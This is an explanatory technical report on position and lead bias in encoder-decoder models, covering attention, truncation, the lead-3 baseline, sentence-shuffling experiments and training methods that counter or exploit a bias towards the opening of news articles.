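# Position bias in encoder-decoder models: why early input can dominate the output

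## How an encoder-decoder reads its input, and what counts as position bias

An encoder-decoder model, also called a sequence-to-sequence model, is a neural network that turns one sequence into another, such as an article into a summary or an English sentence into a German one. Its encoder turns the input into vectors (lists of numbers), and its decoder writes the output from those vectors, one small piece of text at a time. In the decoder-only models behind GPT and most chatbots, a single network instead handles input and output as one running text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, still describe the encoder-decoder as the standard architecture for machine translation.

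A model has position bias when it relies on some parts of the input more than their content justifies, or more than a human doing the same task would. In encoder-decoder models, the favoured part is most often the beginning. A summarizer with this bias can write fluent, accurate sentences about the first paragraphs of a story but leave out the ending.

### One sentence through the model

Jurafsky and Martin use the sentence "The green witch arrived", which becomes "Llegó la bruja verde" in Spanish. A translation model first splits the English sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In this example, each word can be one token. The model then replaces each token with a vector of learned numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the network design that current encoder-decoder models are based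 on. In the original Transformer, each of these vectors has 512 entries.

At this stage the model has four vectors and no record of their order. Attention, the Transformer's central operation, treats its input as an unordered set, so "arrived witch green The" would produce the same output vectors as "The green witch arrived", only shuffled. The model therefore needs a position encoding, a signal that marks each token's position. Vaswani and colleagues add to each token's vector a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values that depends only on the token's position, with wavelengths from about 6 to about 63,000 positions. They also tried learned position vectors and got nearly identical translation scores, but chose the fixed pattern because it might work on inputs beyond the training length, the length of the longest input used in training.

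The encoder then passes the four vectors through a stack of layers, six in the original Transformer. For each token, a layer computes a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, then passes it through a small network to produce the token's new vector. The new vector for "witch" can include information from both "green" before it and "arrived" after it, so this is called a two-way encoder. It outputs one vector per input token, each influenced by the whole sentence.

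The decoder connects to these vectors through cross-attention, the step in which it weighs the encoded input tokens before it writes the next output token. The formula is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tables of numbers. Each row of $Q$ is a query, a vector that the decoder computes from the output so far. Each row of $K$ is a key and each row of $V$ a value. Both come from the encoder, with one key and one value per input token. The product $QK^{T}$ ($T$ means that rows and columns swap places) holds one score for every pair of query and key, and the score is high when the two vectors match well. $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. In the original model it is 64, so the division shrinks every score by a factor of 8, which keeps the scores in a range where training works. The softmax turns the scores into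 positive weights that add up to 1. For one query $q$ and input token $j$, out of $n$ input tokens, the weight is

$$\alpha_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}e^{s_l}},\qquad s_j=\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $k_j$ is the key of token $j$ and $s_j$ its score. The result of the step is the average of the values under these weights.

The first Spanish word, "Llegó", translates the last English word, "arrived". Suppose the scores are 1 for "The", 0 for "green", 1 for "witch" and 3 for "arrived". Their exponentials are 2.7, 1, 2.7 and 20.1. Dividing each by their sum, 26.5, gives weights of 0.10, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.76, so about three quarters of the mixture the decoder receives comes from "arrived". The rest of the decoder converts this mixture into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and in a well-trained model "Llegó" has the highest probability. The decoder then also takes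 "Llegó" as input, computes a new query and repeats the procedure for "la".

The formula has no term for a token's position in the input, so "The" gains nothing by coming first. Position can matter only through the vectors, which carry the position encoding and reflect how the model learned to use it in training.

The decoder's attention to its own earlier output runs in one direction, because a causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues enforce the mask by setting every forbidden score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weight zero. The full correct translation is present during training, so without the mask the model could copy the next word instead of predicting it. But the mask covers only the decoder's output. Every output token can attend to every encoded input token, and attention inside the encoder runs both ways.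 Theorems that derive position bias from the causal mask therefore do not carry over to the encoded input without further argument.

A decoder-only model applies the causal mask to the input as well, so its vector for the first input word cannot reflect anything that follows. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of this in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, while designing T5, an encoder-decoder that treats every task as text in and text out. They trained two decoder-only models of equal size. On SQuAD, a question-answering test, the model with the usual mask scored 61.1, and the one with the mask lifted over the input scored 78.9. An encoder-decoder that used the same amount of computation, but had twice the parameters, scored 80.9. The gaps were much smaller on news summarization, where the three models scored 17.9,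 18.6 and 19.2, in the same order. These are overall scores, so they do not show which parts of the input account for the loss.

### From one vector to attention

Encoder-decoder models predate the Transformer. The translation models of 2014 used recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time and update a fixed-size vector, called the hidden state, at every step. In the basic version, the decoder received only the encoder's final state. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, encoded every English sentence, whatever its length, as 8,000 numbers, which a second network used to write the French translation.

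This scheme translated long sentences poorly. In *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) tested a model of the same general type using BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by the word sequences it shares with a human one. The model scored 21.0 on sentences of 10 to 20 words and 13.9 on the full test set, while an older phrase-based system scored about 32 or 33 on both. They argued that a fixed-size vector lacks the capacity for a long sentence, so the network may "sacrifice" some topics to keep others. But they trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, so the experiment doesn't show whether the problem was limited capacity or too little training on long inputs.

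Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) pointed out in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* that recurrent networks tend to represent recent inputs better, so the first words of the sentence are the most likely to be lost. Sutskever and colleagues used a remedy that seems to fit this problem. They fed the English sentence in backwards and left the French in its normal order, and BLEU rose from 25.9 to 30.6.

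Sutskever and colleagues had no complete explanation for this result, but they offered one about training. They did not say that the network had been forgetting the opening words, though people often take the result as evidence of that. The tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) explains the training effect using the distance between each source word and its translation. In a four-word sentence whose translation follows the same word order, each source word is four steps from its counterpart. Reversing the source changes the distances to 1, 3, 5 and 7. The average is still four, but the first pair is now adjacent, so the model can learn that short link first and learn the longer ones from there. This depends on the two languages having similar word order. When translating "The green witch arrived" as "Llegó la bruja verde", reversal would make the first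 output word harder to learn, because it would move "arrived" from right beside "Llegó" to four steps away.

Two further observations weigh against the idea that these models simply forget the start of the input. Sutskever and colleagues expected reversing the input to improve the early part of the translation at the expense of the later part, but found that their models did much better on long sentences. Bahdanau and colleagues examined a long sentence that a one-vector model had mistranslated, and found the error at the end. The sentence defined a doctor's right to admit patients to a hospital, based on the doctor's status as a health care worker there. The French was sound up to the words for "medical centre", but the closing clause became something about a state of health.

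Bahdanau and colleagues removed the bottleneck. Their encoder kept one vector for every input word, and their decoder computed a weighted average of these vectors before each output word, with softmax weights as in the formula above. A small neural network computed the scores, whereas the Transformer uses the product of a query and a key. The encoder joined the outputs of two recurrent networks, one reading forwards and one backwards, so each word's vector covered both the words before it and the words after it. When both were trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the attention model scored 26.8 and the one-vector model 17.8. An attention model trained on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.5, still higher than the one-vector model trained on the longer sentences. The weights were also easy to interpret. In translating "European Economic Area" into French, the decoder skipped ahead two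 words to draw on "Area" for "zone", then worked backwards through "Economic" and "European" for the next words.

Vaswani and colleagues then dropped the recurrent networks and kept the attention. This removed the recurrent encoder's built-in bias towards the input it processed last, and left the position encoding as the Transformer encoder's only information about order.

### When following the opening is a bias

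A summary that draws mostly on the first sentences of an article may be a good summary. In *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models*, Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra (2024) call a model positionally biased only if it relies heavily on sections of the input that human summaries of the same texts do not use. In their example, a man loses his phone while kayaking and finds it hours later on the riverbank. The human summary is about the recovery of the phone, while the model's summary stops at the loss. Both are accurate, but the model's is biased because it draws on the start of the story and the human's draws on the end. If the human summary had also stopped at the loss, the model's summary would not have been biased, and one that covered only the recovery would have been. To measure bias across whole datasets, Chhabra and colleagues compute a distance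 between the places that human and model summaries draw on.

One weakness of this standard is that human summaries are a matter of taste. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) describes the choice of content in its reference summaries as quite subjective, and notes that an article of 39 sentences offers many equally valid sets of three or four highlights. A single mismatch between a model and one human is therefore weak evidence of position bias, but a consistent mismatch over thousands of articles is stronger evidence.

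For tasks where a question has one answer in one passage, a researcher can use a different test, which is to move that passage to the beginning, middle or end of the input and change nothing else. The content is the same each time, so any change in accuracy is due to position.

Lead bias is position bias in favour of the beginning. According to Chhabra and colleagues, the term had no formal definition before their work, and most papers used it for summaries drawn from the first few sentences of the article. That usage leaves out the comparison to human summaries, so it also covers cases where favouring the beginning is sensible. Here, lead bias means only favouring the beginning more than human summaries do.

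Lost in the middle is the pattern in which a model uses the start and end of its input better than the middle. The phrase goes back to Liu and colleagues, who tested decoder-only models. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) summarizes their finding that, when models answer questions over several documents or retrieve values from a list, accuracy is highest if the relevant item is at the beginning or end, and falls as the input grows. A plot of accuracy against the answer's position is U-shaped for lost in the middle, but falls from left to right for pure lead bias. A test that compares only the beginning with the middle cannot distinguish the two, because accuracy drops between those positions in both cases.

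The U shape can also change with input length. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) reports that in decoder-only models it fades once the input fills more than about half of the context window, the longest input the model accepts. The advantage of the beginning shrinks, and at full length accuracy is best for information at the end, then the middle, then the start. So a finding that a model has or lacks lead bias may not hold for input lengths that weren't tested.

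### A "position bias" that is not a fault

The "relative position bias" in T5 is different from the position bias this report covers. Whenever one token attends to another within the encoder or within the decoder's own output, T5 adds a learned number to the attention score, rather than adding waves to the token vectors. The number depends on how far apart the two tokens are and in which direction. "Bias" here is the ordinary mathematical term for a constant added to a sum. Since the softmax exponentiates the scores, adding a number $b$ multiplies a token's share, before rescaling, by $e^{b}$, so a value of 1 makes it about 2.7 times as large.

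T5 learns 32 such numbers for each attention head, one of several attention computations that run in parallel. Each distance below eight tokens has its own number. Beyond that, ranges of distances share a number, and all distances past 128 tokens share one number on each side. Chi, Fan and Rudnicky (2023), in *Attention Alignment and Flexible Positional Embeddings Improve Transformer Length Extrapolation*, plotted the numbers for the encoder of a large T5 model and found that one head gives more weight to nearby tokens, while another gives them less weight so that it can attend to distant ones.

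These numbers depend on the distance between two tokens, not on how far either is from the start of the document, so a large value doesn't show that the model favors the start. Like any part of a trained model, they could still contribute to position bias in the sense of Chhabra and colleagues. A paper on T5's "position bias" may well be about this component alone.

### Scores, cut-offs and three possible causes

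Much of the evidence on summarizers is reported in ROUGE scores, which measure how much a summary's words and phrases overlap with those of a human-written one. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. The usual score balances the share of the human summary that the model's summary matches against the share of the model's summary that the human one matches.

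In the kayak example, the human summary has 19 words and the model's has 20. They share six: "kayaking", "with", "phone" and three instances of "a". That gives a ROUGE-1 of about 0.3, which doesn't show that the model missed the ending. ROUGE can also give a low score to a good summary. See and colleagues describe an article on people smuggling for which "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" would be a fair summary, yet it scores zero because it shares no words with the reference.

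The standard baseline is lead-3, which takes the first three sentences of an article as its summary and involves no learning. The news articles that See and colleagues used average 39 sentences, so lead-3 leaves out more than nine tenths of the text. If it still scores well, the human summaries must overlap heavily with the openings of the articles. That overlap is a property of the dataset and doesn't depend on any model.

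Truncation means cutting off the input after a fixed number of tokens. See and colleagues kept the first 400 tokens of each article, while the average article had 781. A model cannot use text it never receives, so truncation may make its output favour the beginning of an article even if its attention is spread evenly over the tokens that remain.

Researchers have proposed three broad causes for position bias. The first is the training data. Journalists tend to put the main facts first, and a model that learns from such articles may learn to favor the opening. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) notes similar suspected causes in models that represent whole texts as vectors for search, namely the structure of ordinary writing and truncation before training.

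The second possible source of position bias is the attention mechanism. Attention weights, or the position encoding that feeds them, might favour certain positions regardless of the text. For decoder-only models, *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) describes work that traces the lost-in-the-middle pattern to a matching U-shaped pattern in the attention weights.

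The third is input length. A model has not been trained on positions beyond its training length, and with a longer input the softmax has to divide the same total weight among more tokens. Adding 1,000 tokens with a score of 0 to the witch sentence reduces the weight on "arrived" from 0.76 to 0.02. Chi and colleagues measured this effect in the encoder of Flan-T5-XL, a version of T5 with extra training on instructions. On one retrieval task, the largest attention weight averaged 0.28 with inputs of 512 tokens and 0.12 with inputs of 15,000. This alone is not position bias, since attention could weaken equally at all positions. But Chi and colleagues suspect that it weakens more in the middle, because a passage there has long stretches of text competing with it on both sides.

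The three causes should produce different results. A bias that comes from the data should shrink when a model trains on texts whose key facts are spread evenly. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) tests this by retraining each of eight search models on datasets that differ only in where the relevant passage appears. A bias that comes from attention should persist after such retraining. A bias that comes from length should be weak on short inputs and grow as they approach or exceed the training length. In practice the causes overlap. A summarizer trained on articles cut at 400 tokens learns only from openings and also has a short training length, so if it neglects the second half of a long document, either fact could be the reason.

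## News summarizers that scored higher when the article was cut short

See and colleagues' summarizer, which read 400 tokens of each article, scored higher when it was given less text. It is a recurrent encoder-decoder with attention, similar in design to Bahdanau's translation model, with two additions. One lets the decoder copy words from the article, which helps with names outside its vocabulary. The other keeps a running total of the attention each article word has received and penalizes the decoder for returning to the same words, because earlier versions produced repetitive summaries.

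See and colleagues trained and tested their model on CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of about 312,000 online news articles with summaries averaging 56 tokens. They cut the articles short partly to save computing time, but inputs of 400 tokens, about 20 sentences, also gave significantly higher ROUGE scores than inputs of 800. They did not publish the scores for 800 tokens, so the size of the gap is unknown.

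The first 800 tokens of an article include the first 400, so a summarizer that was good at choosing content could ignore the extra text and score at least as well. This one must have chosen worse when it had more to choose from, and truncating the article removed some of the text it could wrongly select. Training on longer inputs may also have been harder, since See and colleagues found it efficient to start training on very short extracts and lengthen them later.

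Even with the cut, the best version did not reach lead-3:

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention model without the additions | 31.33 | 11.81 | 28.83 |
| With copying | 36.44 | 15.66 | 33.42 |
| With copying and the penalty on repetition | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 |
| Lead-3 | 40.34 | 17.70 | 36.57 |

The margin of error on each score is at most 0.25, so the ROUGE-1 gap of 0.81 is probably real, while the ROUGE-L gap could be noise. The best model also wrote somewhat like lead-3, copying whole sentences from the article 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the human summaries.

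When an article is cut to its first 400 tokens, lead bias within those tokens is only partial, because a striking fact in the fifteenth sentence can still get the decoder's attention. Cross-attention has no keys for the text after the cut, so the decoder ignores all of it, however important it is.

The cut also removes a lot of material that human summaries use. Kedzie, McKeown and Daumé (2018), in *Content Selection in Deep Learning Models of Summarization*, identified the article sentences that best match each human summary in CNN/Daily Mail and found 28.3% of them in the second half of the article. In an article of average length (781 tokens), a cut at 400 tokens falls just past the middle and removes roughly a quarter of these sentences. Because the human summaries cover whole articles, the model is also trained to produce some sentences that the shortened text doesn't support.

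### Why the opening scores so well

See and colleagues attributed the strength of lead-3 partly to the way ROUGE scores summaries and partly to the inverted pyramid, journalists' habit of putting the main facts first. In *Make Lead Bias in Your Favor*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured this pattern by calculating the share of words in each article sentence that also appear in the human summary. In most of the news collections they examined, that share was highest at the beginning of the article.

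*Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization* (Grenander, Dong and colleagues, 2019) includes two articles that show how the convention of putting the main news first can help or fail a summarizer. The first three sentences of a cricket report give the result, the two highest scorers, the totals and the date of the next match, and the human summary gives nearly the same information in nearly the same words. The other article opens with three general sentences about standing up for one's beliefs. Its human summary reports that a pizza restaurant in Indiana shut down after an online threat and that its owners had said they would refuse to cater a same-sex wedding, none of which appears in the three opening sentences that Lead-3 selects.

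See and colleagues' other explanation concerns ROUGE. Human summaries sometimes include a detail from deep in the story, but which detail is hard to predict. A system that picks one will usually miss, whereas the opening matches more often than any other fixed choice. Using the opening is therefore safer and scores higher on average, even if readers would have been happy with a later detail. Keeping the article's own wording is safer for the same reason.

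See and colleagues also scored their systems with METEOR, which gives credit for synonyms, shared word stems and paraphrases, to test how much of lead-3's advantage is due to ROUGE's exact word matching. The model scored 18.72 and lead-3 scored 22.21, a wider gap than on ROUGE-1, so exact matching is not the main reason lead-3 wins. But METEOR still compares each output with a single human summary, so it also penalizes reasonable choices of content that differ from the human's.

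Some benchmarks reward the opening of an article so heavily that they measure little else. Khan, Mohd and colleagues (2026), in *Can Classical Semantic-Extractive Summarization Be Evaluated in Hindi?*, tested a non-neural system that rates each sentence on seven features, including length, proper names and position, and selects three sentences. On two collections of Hindi news, it scored 18.6 and 25.6 on ROUGE-1, against 22.8 and 52.2 for lead-3. Three random sentences scored 20.0 on the first collection, also beating the system. Each time Khan and colleagues increased the weight of the position feature, the system's score rose, until it levelled off at about the lead-3 score.

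In one example from Khan and colleagues, the system without the position feature summarized a preview of a cricket match by choosing the squad lists near the end, because its other features gave high scores to long passages full of names. Those features are partly to blame for the poor summary, but Khan and colleagues argue that the benchmarks are also at fault. The human summaries in the second collection are lightly edited copies of the opening, so a system could not earn credit for finding important material elsewhere.

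The higher score with articles cut to 400 tokens means that the summaries were closer, on average, to what the CNN/Daily Mail editors wrote, but not necessarily better for readers of the less typical stories.

### Shuffling the sentences

Kedzie and colleagues tested whether a trained model had learned to depend on position by removing the position signal during training and measuring how well the model still performed.

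Their models select sentences from the article instead of writing new ones. Each model turns every sentence into a vector and estimates the probability that the sentence belongs in the summary. It then adds the highest-ranked sentences until the summary reaches a word limit, which is 100 words for news. The model in the shuffling test has an encoder and a decoder joined by attention, much like See's, but its decoder produces a probability for each article sentence instead of words. Selection makes position easy to measure, since every output sentence has a known place in the article. But a decoder that writes can do things these models can't, such as merge facts from two paragraphs, so the results apply to written summaries only by analogy.

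Because nobody had marked the correct sentences by hand, Kedzie and colleagues built the training labels automatically, adding sentences one by one to get the highest ROUGE-1 score against the human summary.

One version of the model was trained on documents in their normal order and another on documents with their sentences randomly shuffled. Both then summarized unshuffled documents. In the shuffled training data, an important sentence is equally likely to appear anywhere, so the model can't learn to favor a position. If a model relies mostly on content, training on shuffled documents should lower its scores only slightly. The scores below are ROUGE-2 recall, the share of the human summary's word pairs that the output contains. The lead baseline takes the opening words of the document up to the length limit.

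| Documents | Lead baseline | Trained in order | Trained on shuffled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 24.4 | 25.6 | 21.7 |
| New York Times | 32.3 | 35.7 | 25.6 |
| DUC 2002 (news) | 21.5 | 22.8 | 21.2 |
| Personal stories from Reddit | 10.9 | 13.6 | 13.5 |
| Office meetings (AMI) | 2.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Medical articles (PubMed) | 9.3 | 17.7 | 14.9 |

On all three news collections, the model trained on shuffled text did worse than simply using the article's opening as the summary. Shuffling also hurt more when fewer of the useful sentences came from the second half of the article. That share is 11.4% for the New York Times, where the score fell by 10.1 points, 28.3% for CNN/Daily Mail, where it fell by 3.9, and 31% for DUC, where it fell by 1.6. Three collections are too few to prove a trend, but this is the order one would expect if the models had learned position from the data.

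On CNN/Daily Mail, 58% of the sentences the normally trained model chose were also in the lead baseline's summary. After shuffled training, the overlap fell to 35.2%. But overlap alone is weak evidence of a harmful habit, because the overlap was similar on the Reddit stories, where shuffling made no significant difference.

Outside news, shuffling had mixed effects. The model for meetings improved slightly, which fits the view in *PoSum-Bench* (Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues, 2025) that dialogues and meetings spread important information more evenly than news does. But the test sets had only 48 Reddit stories and 20 meetings, so a modest loss could have gone unnoticed. On medical articles, the model lost 2.8 points. The opening of those articles scored about half as much as the trained model's summaries, so the model probably hadn't learned to prefer the beginning. It may have learned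 the usual order of sections in a medical paper. A loss from shuffling shows that a model relies on order, but showing that it relies on the opening also requires a comparison with the lead baseline.

Kedzie and colleagues also removed whole classes of words to see how much the models used them. Without nouns, a selector's score fell from 25.4 to 25.3 on CNN/Daily Mail, from 5.5 to 3.8 on meetings, and from 17.0 to 15.7 on medical articles. A model that judged the importance of news content would probably lose more than 0.1 points without nouns. Kedzie and colleagues concluded that the news models mostly learn to recognize the style of an article's beginning.

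The shuffling test removes the position signal, but it also makes the text less coherent. A sentence that begins with "he said" may end up ahead of the sentence that names the speaker, so the model may have learned less because its training articles made less sense. *Not Lost After All* (Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the method on this ground.

Grenander and colleagues had already tried to separate the two effects, using a sentence selector called BanditSum. They trained versions of it on normal, shuffled and reversed articles, and tested each version on all three arrangements. The scores are averages of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L:

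| Training articles | Tested on normal | Tested on shuffled | Tested on reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 33.85 | 26.18 | 20.71 |
| Shuffled | 30.88 | 29.70 | 29.79 |
| Reversed | 21.35 | 26.32 | 33.59 |

An article with its sentences in reverse order is also incoherent, yet the version trained and tested on reversed articles scored within 0.3 points of the one trained and tested on normal articles. The selector seems not to need a sensible order as long as the lead is always in the same place, in this case at the end. Reversal keeps neighbouring sentences together, so it damages the text less than shuffling does, but it is still difficult to explain the results in the table by coherence alone.

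The middle row, about 30 in every arrangement, is a rough estimate of how well the selector could do from content. On normal articles, using the lead's reliable position added about three points, enough to pass lead-3, which scored 32.68. Grenander and colleagues also put a sentence from an unrelated article at the top of each test article. The normally trained version dropped from 33.85 to 31.71, while a version trained on articles with such insertions scored 33.41 on the altered test articles.

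### Why the opening is the rational bet

A simple calculation shows how ordinary training can produce this behaviour without any flaw in the attention mechanism. Suppose that, in the training articles, sentence 1 belongs in the summary with probability 0.6 and sentence 20 with probability 0.05. Suppose also that the model has learned a useful content cue, such as a casualty figure, which multiplies the odds that a sentence belongs in the summary by 5. The odds of a probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, so a sentence with the cue has the new probability

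$$p'=\frac{5\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}}{1+5\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

Sentence 20 starts with odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. The cue raises them to 0.26, a probability of 0.21. Sentence 1 has a probability of 0.6 without any cue, so a model that has to pick one sentence picks sentence 1. The cue would have to multiply sentence 20's odds by more than 28 to change the decision.

Now suppose the important sentences are spread evenly, so that every sentence starts with a probability of 0.1. The cue raises sentence 20's odds from 0.11 to 0.56, which makes its probability 0.36. Sentence 1 stays at 0.1, so the model picks sentence 20. The cue is as strong as before, and only the starting probabilities differ.

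With the news-like figures, picking sentence 1 is the right decision, because it is correct 60% of the time and the alternative is correct 21% of the time. But a model that always makes the more likely choice uses sentence 1 in nearly all of its summaries, while human summaries use it in 60%, so over a whole dataset the model can be biased in the sense of Chhabra and colleagues. Grenander and colleagues found a similar pattern. When they searched for the three article sentences with the highest ROUGE score against each human summary, only 27% of those sentences were among the first three of the article, while BanditSum took 70% of its sentences from those first three.

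The calculation may also explain why the news models hardly used nouns. When training rewards a model for its final picks, learning a cue that never changes those picks doesn't increase the reward. With the even spread, however, learning the cue raises the chance of a correct pick from 0.1 to 0.36. A strong position signal can keep a model from learning the content signals it would need for other kinds of text. If that model summarizes an interview or a meeting, it still applies the odds it learned from news.

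### Training against the lead

Grenander and colleagues tried to get selectors to consider sentences further down the article while keeping the benefit of position on ordinary news. They worked with BanditSum and another selector, RNES. Both use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out selections and receives a reward, here the ROUGE score of the sentences it chose.

The first method was multi-stage training. The model trained for two passes on shuffled articles, to make it learn about content, and then for two more on the normal ones. This did very little. BanditSum's ROUGE-1 score was 41.68 with and without the shuffled stage, and the share of its sentences that came from the lead rose slightly, from 69.87% to 70.77%. This is unsurprising given the odds calculation, because the second stage restores the original probabilities and the model can relearn them.

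The second method added an auxiliary loss, an extra penalty during training. For each sentence $s_i$ of an article, Grenander and colleagues computed $r(s_i,G)$, its average ROUGE score against the human summary $G$, and turned these scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$P_R(i)=\frac{r(s_i,G)}{\sum_{j} r(s_j,G)}$$

They then turned the model's own sentence scores into shares $P_M(i)$ in the same way and penalized the difference between the two:

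$$\mathcal{L}_{KL}=\sum_i P_R(i)\,\log\frac{P_R(i)}{P_M(i)}$$

The penalty is zero when the two sets of shares agree and large when the model gives almost no share to a sentence that resembles the human summary. BanditSum was prone to this because its scores had settled at nearly 0 or nearly 1 by the end of training, and most of the scores near 1 went to the first three sentences. At every training step, the penalty pushes the model to score a useful sentence in the second half of the article higher, even if the model would never have selected it.

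The auxiliary loss raised ROUGE-1 from 41.68 to 41.81 and the average of the three ROUGE scores by 0.15. The gain was small but statistically significant. Overlap with the lead fell from 69.87% to 65.13%. A simpler penalty, which only discouraged the model from being too certain and contained no information about which sentences mattered, cut the overlap to a similar 64.83%, but its ROUGE gain was smaller and not significant. Most of the shift away from the lead may therefore come from making the model less certain rather than teaching it what is important.

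Averages over the whole test set don't show how much lead bias lowers scores on articles whose best summary sentences come late. Grenander and colleagues picked out the 100 test articles where those sentences come latest. On these, the best possible selection scored 42.21 on the three-way average and lead-3 scored 20.18. BanditSum scored 21.63, and 21.96 with the auxiliary loss, about half the best possible score. On the 100 articles whose best sentences come earliest, the auxiliary loss lowered BanditSum's score from 43.10 to 42.63, and lead-3 beat every model with 46.17. With only 100 articles in each group, differences of a few tenths don't mean much, but the gap of about 20 points between BanditSum and the best possible selection on the late articles is large enough to matter.

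The 2025 paper *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* reports a similar trade-off in large language models that must cite the passages behind their summaries. All the untuned models neglected evidence in the middle of their input. Further training on documents in normal order improved the quality of the citations and evidence without much reducing the bias. Training on shuffled documents could reduce the bias, but the citations and evidence were worse than after normal training.

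### Training on the lead

Zhu and colleagues took the opposite approach. If journalists put a summary at the top of every story, a large news archive contains millions of articles paired with summaries, and nobody has to write new ones. The team removed the first three sentences from each article and trained a model to write them from the rest.

Zhu and colleagues started from T5 and from BART, an encoder-decoder that had learned to restore corrupted text. Their articles came from three years of online news in Bing's search index. Many openings are not summaries, so they kept an article only if at least 65% of the meaningful words in its first three sentences appeared again later in the text. They also dropped articles that repeated an opening sentence word for word, since the model could have solved those by copying. These and other filters removed about 95% of the collection and left 21.4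 million articles.

The models then summarized six news collections without any training on the human summaries. These are the ROUGE-1 scores, with a lead baseline that Zhu and colleagues fitted to the usual summary length of each collection:

| Collection | Lead baseline | BART | BART after lead training | T5 | T5 after lead training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUC 2003 | 21.30 | 6.69 | 20.43 | 10.11 | 20.05 |
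| DUC 2004 | 20.91 | 13.58 | 21.88 | 13.61 | 21.22 |
| XSum | 16.30 | 19.26 | 26.18 | 19.66 | 26.06 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 40.34 | 32.83 | 40.52 | 39.68 | 38.47 |
| New York Times | 39.58 | 32.18 | 37.41 | 32.78 | 40.27 |
| Gigaword | 21.86 | 22.07 | 25.14 | 15.67 | 24.00 |

Scores rose substantially in eleven of the twelve comparisons and fell only for T5 on CNN/Daily Mail, by 1.2 points. Zhu and colleagues describe the DUC 2003 result for BART as an increase of 13.7%, but it is an increase of 13.7 ROUGE points, about three times the original score. These gains are not comparable with Grenander's 0.15 because BART and T5 started without any training in news summarization, while BanditSum had already trained on hundreds of thousands of human summaries.

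The benefit appeared in human ratings as well as ROUGE scores. Judges rated the relevance of the summaries from 1 to 5. On XSum, which has one-sentence summaries of BBC stories, BART's rating rose from 3.33 to 4.25 after the lead training, compared with 3.17 for the lead baseline. On DUC 2003, it rose from 2.91 to 3.95, just above the lead baseline's 3.83.

It is less clear whether this training makes a model more or less dependent on the opening. Zhu and colleagues argue that it forces the model to understand the whole article, because copying the beginning of the shortened input rarely reproduces the missing sentences. As evidence, they report that after the lead training, BART's XSum summaries contained more phrases that do not occur in the article's leading sentence.

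The count of new phrases rules out simple copying, but a paraphrase of the lead would also contain them. Even without its lead, a news story in inverted-pyramid form still puts the more important information first. Its fourth and fifth sentences are probably more closely related to the missing lead than its last ones are, so the model could learn to favour the start of whatever input it receives. ROUGE scores and phrase counts don't show which parts of the article the summaries drew on.

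Researchers still use summarizers trained on leads. *BLooP* (2026), a study of summarization with large language models, includes two such encoder-decoders among its baselines. TED was trained on the leads of millions of news articles, and WikiTransfer is a version of BART trained on the openings of Wikipedia articles.

### News summarizers since then

Encoder-decoders no longer lose to lead-3 on CNN/Daily Mail. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, the version of Pegasus trained on the human summaries scores 44.17 on ROUGE-1. *Write Summary Step-by-Step* (2024) measures a dataset's lead bias by dividing the score of See's type of model by the score of the lead baseline. It treats a ratio below 1, as on CNN/Daily Mail, as a sign of strong lead bias. See's best model gives a ratio of 0.98, but Pegasus would give 1.09 on the same articles, so the ratio depends on the quality of the model as well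 as on the data.

A model can also outscore lead-3 without using much of the article beyond its opening, for instance by shortening and combining the first few sentences. In *Naver-News-KO*, Kim (2026) trained KoBART, a Korean version of BART, on about 22,000 economics and technology articles with summaries by the news outlets' own editors. KoBART scored 56.6 on ROUGE-1, compared with 55.1 for lead-3. The gain was larger on ROUGE-2, at 3.7 points, which Kim takes as a sign that the model mainly recombines material from the opening.

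That reading is plausible, since editors often adapt these summaries from the lead, but Kim did not trace the summaries back to their source sentences. The margin over lead-3 comes from a single training run, and Kim notes that it may not exceed the normal variation between runs. The trained model's score is also probably somewhat too high, because 16.8% of the test articles have a near-identical headline in the training data.

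Decoder-only language models that summarize from a prompt behave differently. Rahimi and colleagues traced summaries from five such models to their most likely source sentences, using a separate model that compares sentences by meaning. On a scale from 0 (the start of the article) to 1 (the end), the average source position on CNN/Daily Mail was 0.32 for the human summaries and 0.36 to 0.42 for the models. All five models drew, on average, on later parts of the articles than the human editors did, which is the opposite of lead bias as defined here.

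Rahimi and colleagues joined two documents and swapped their order instead of shuffling sentences. In 27 of 30 comparisons, the swap did not significantly change which positions within each document the model drew from. They take this as evidence that the models select material by content rather than position. But a model that always favoured the opening of each document, regardless of the documents' order, would produce the same result.

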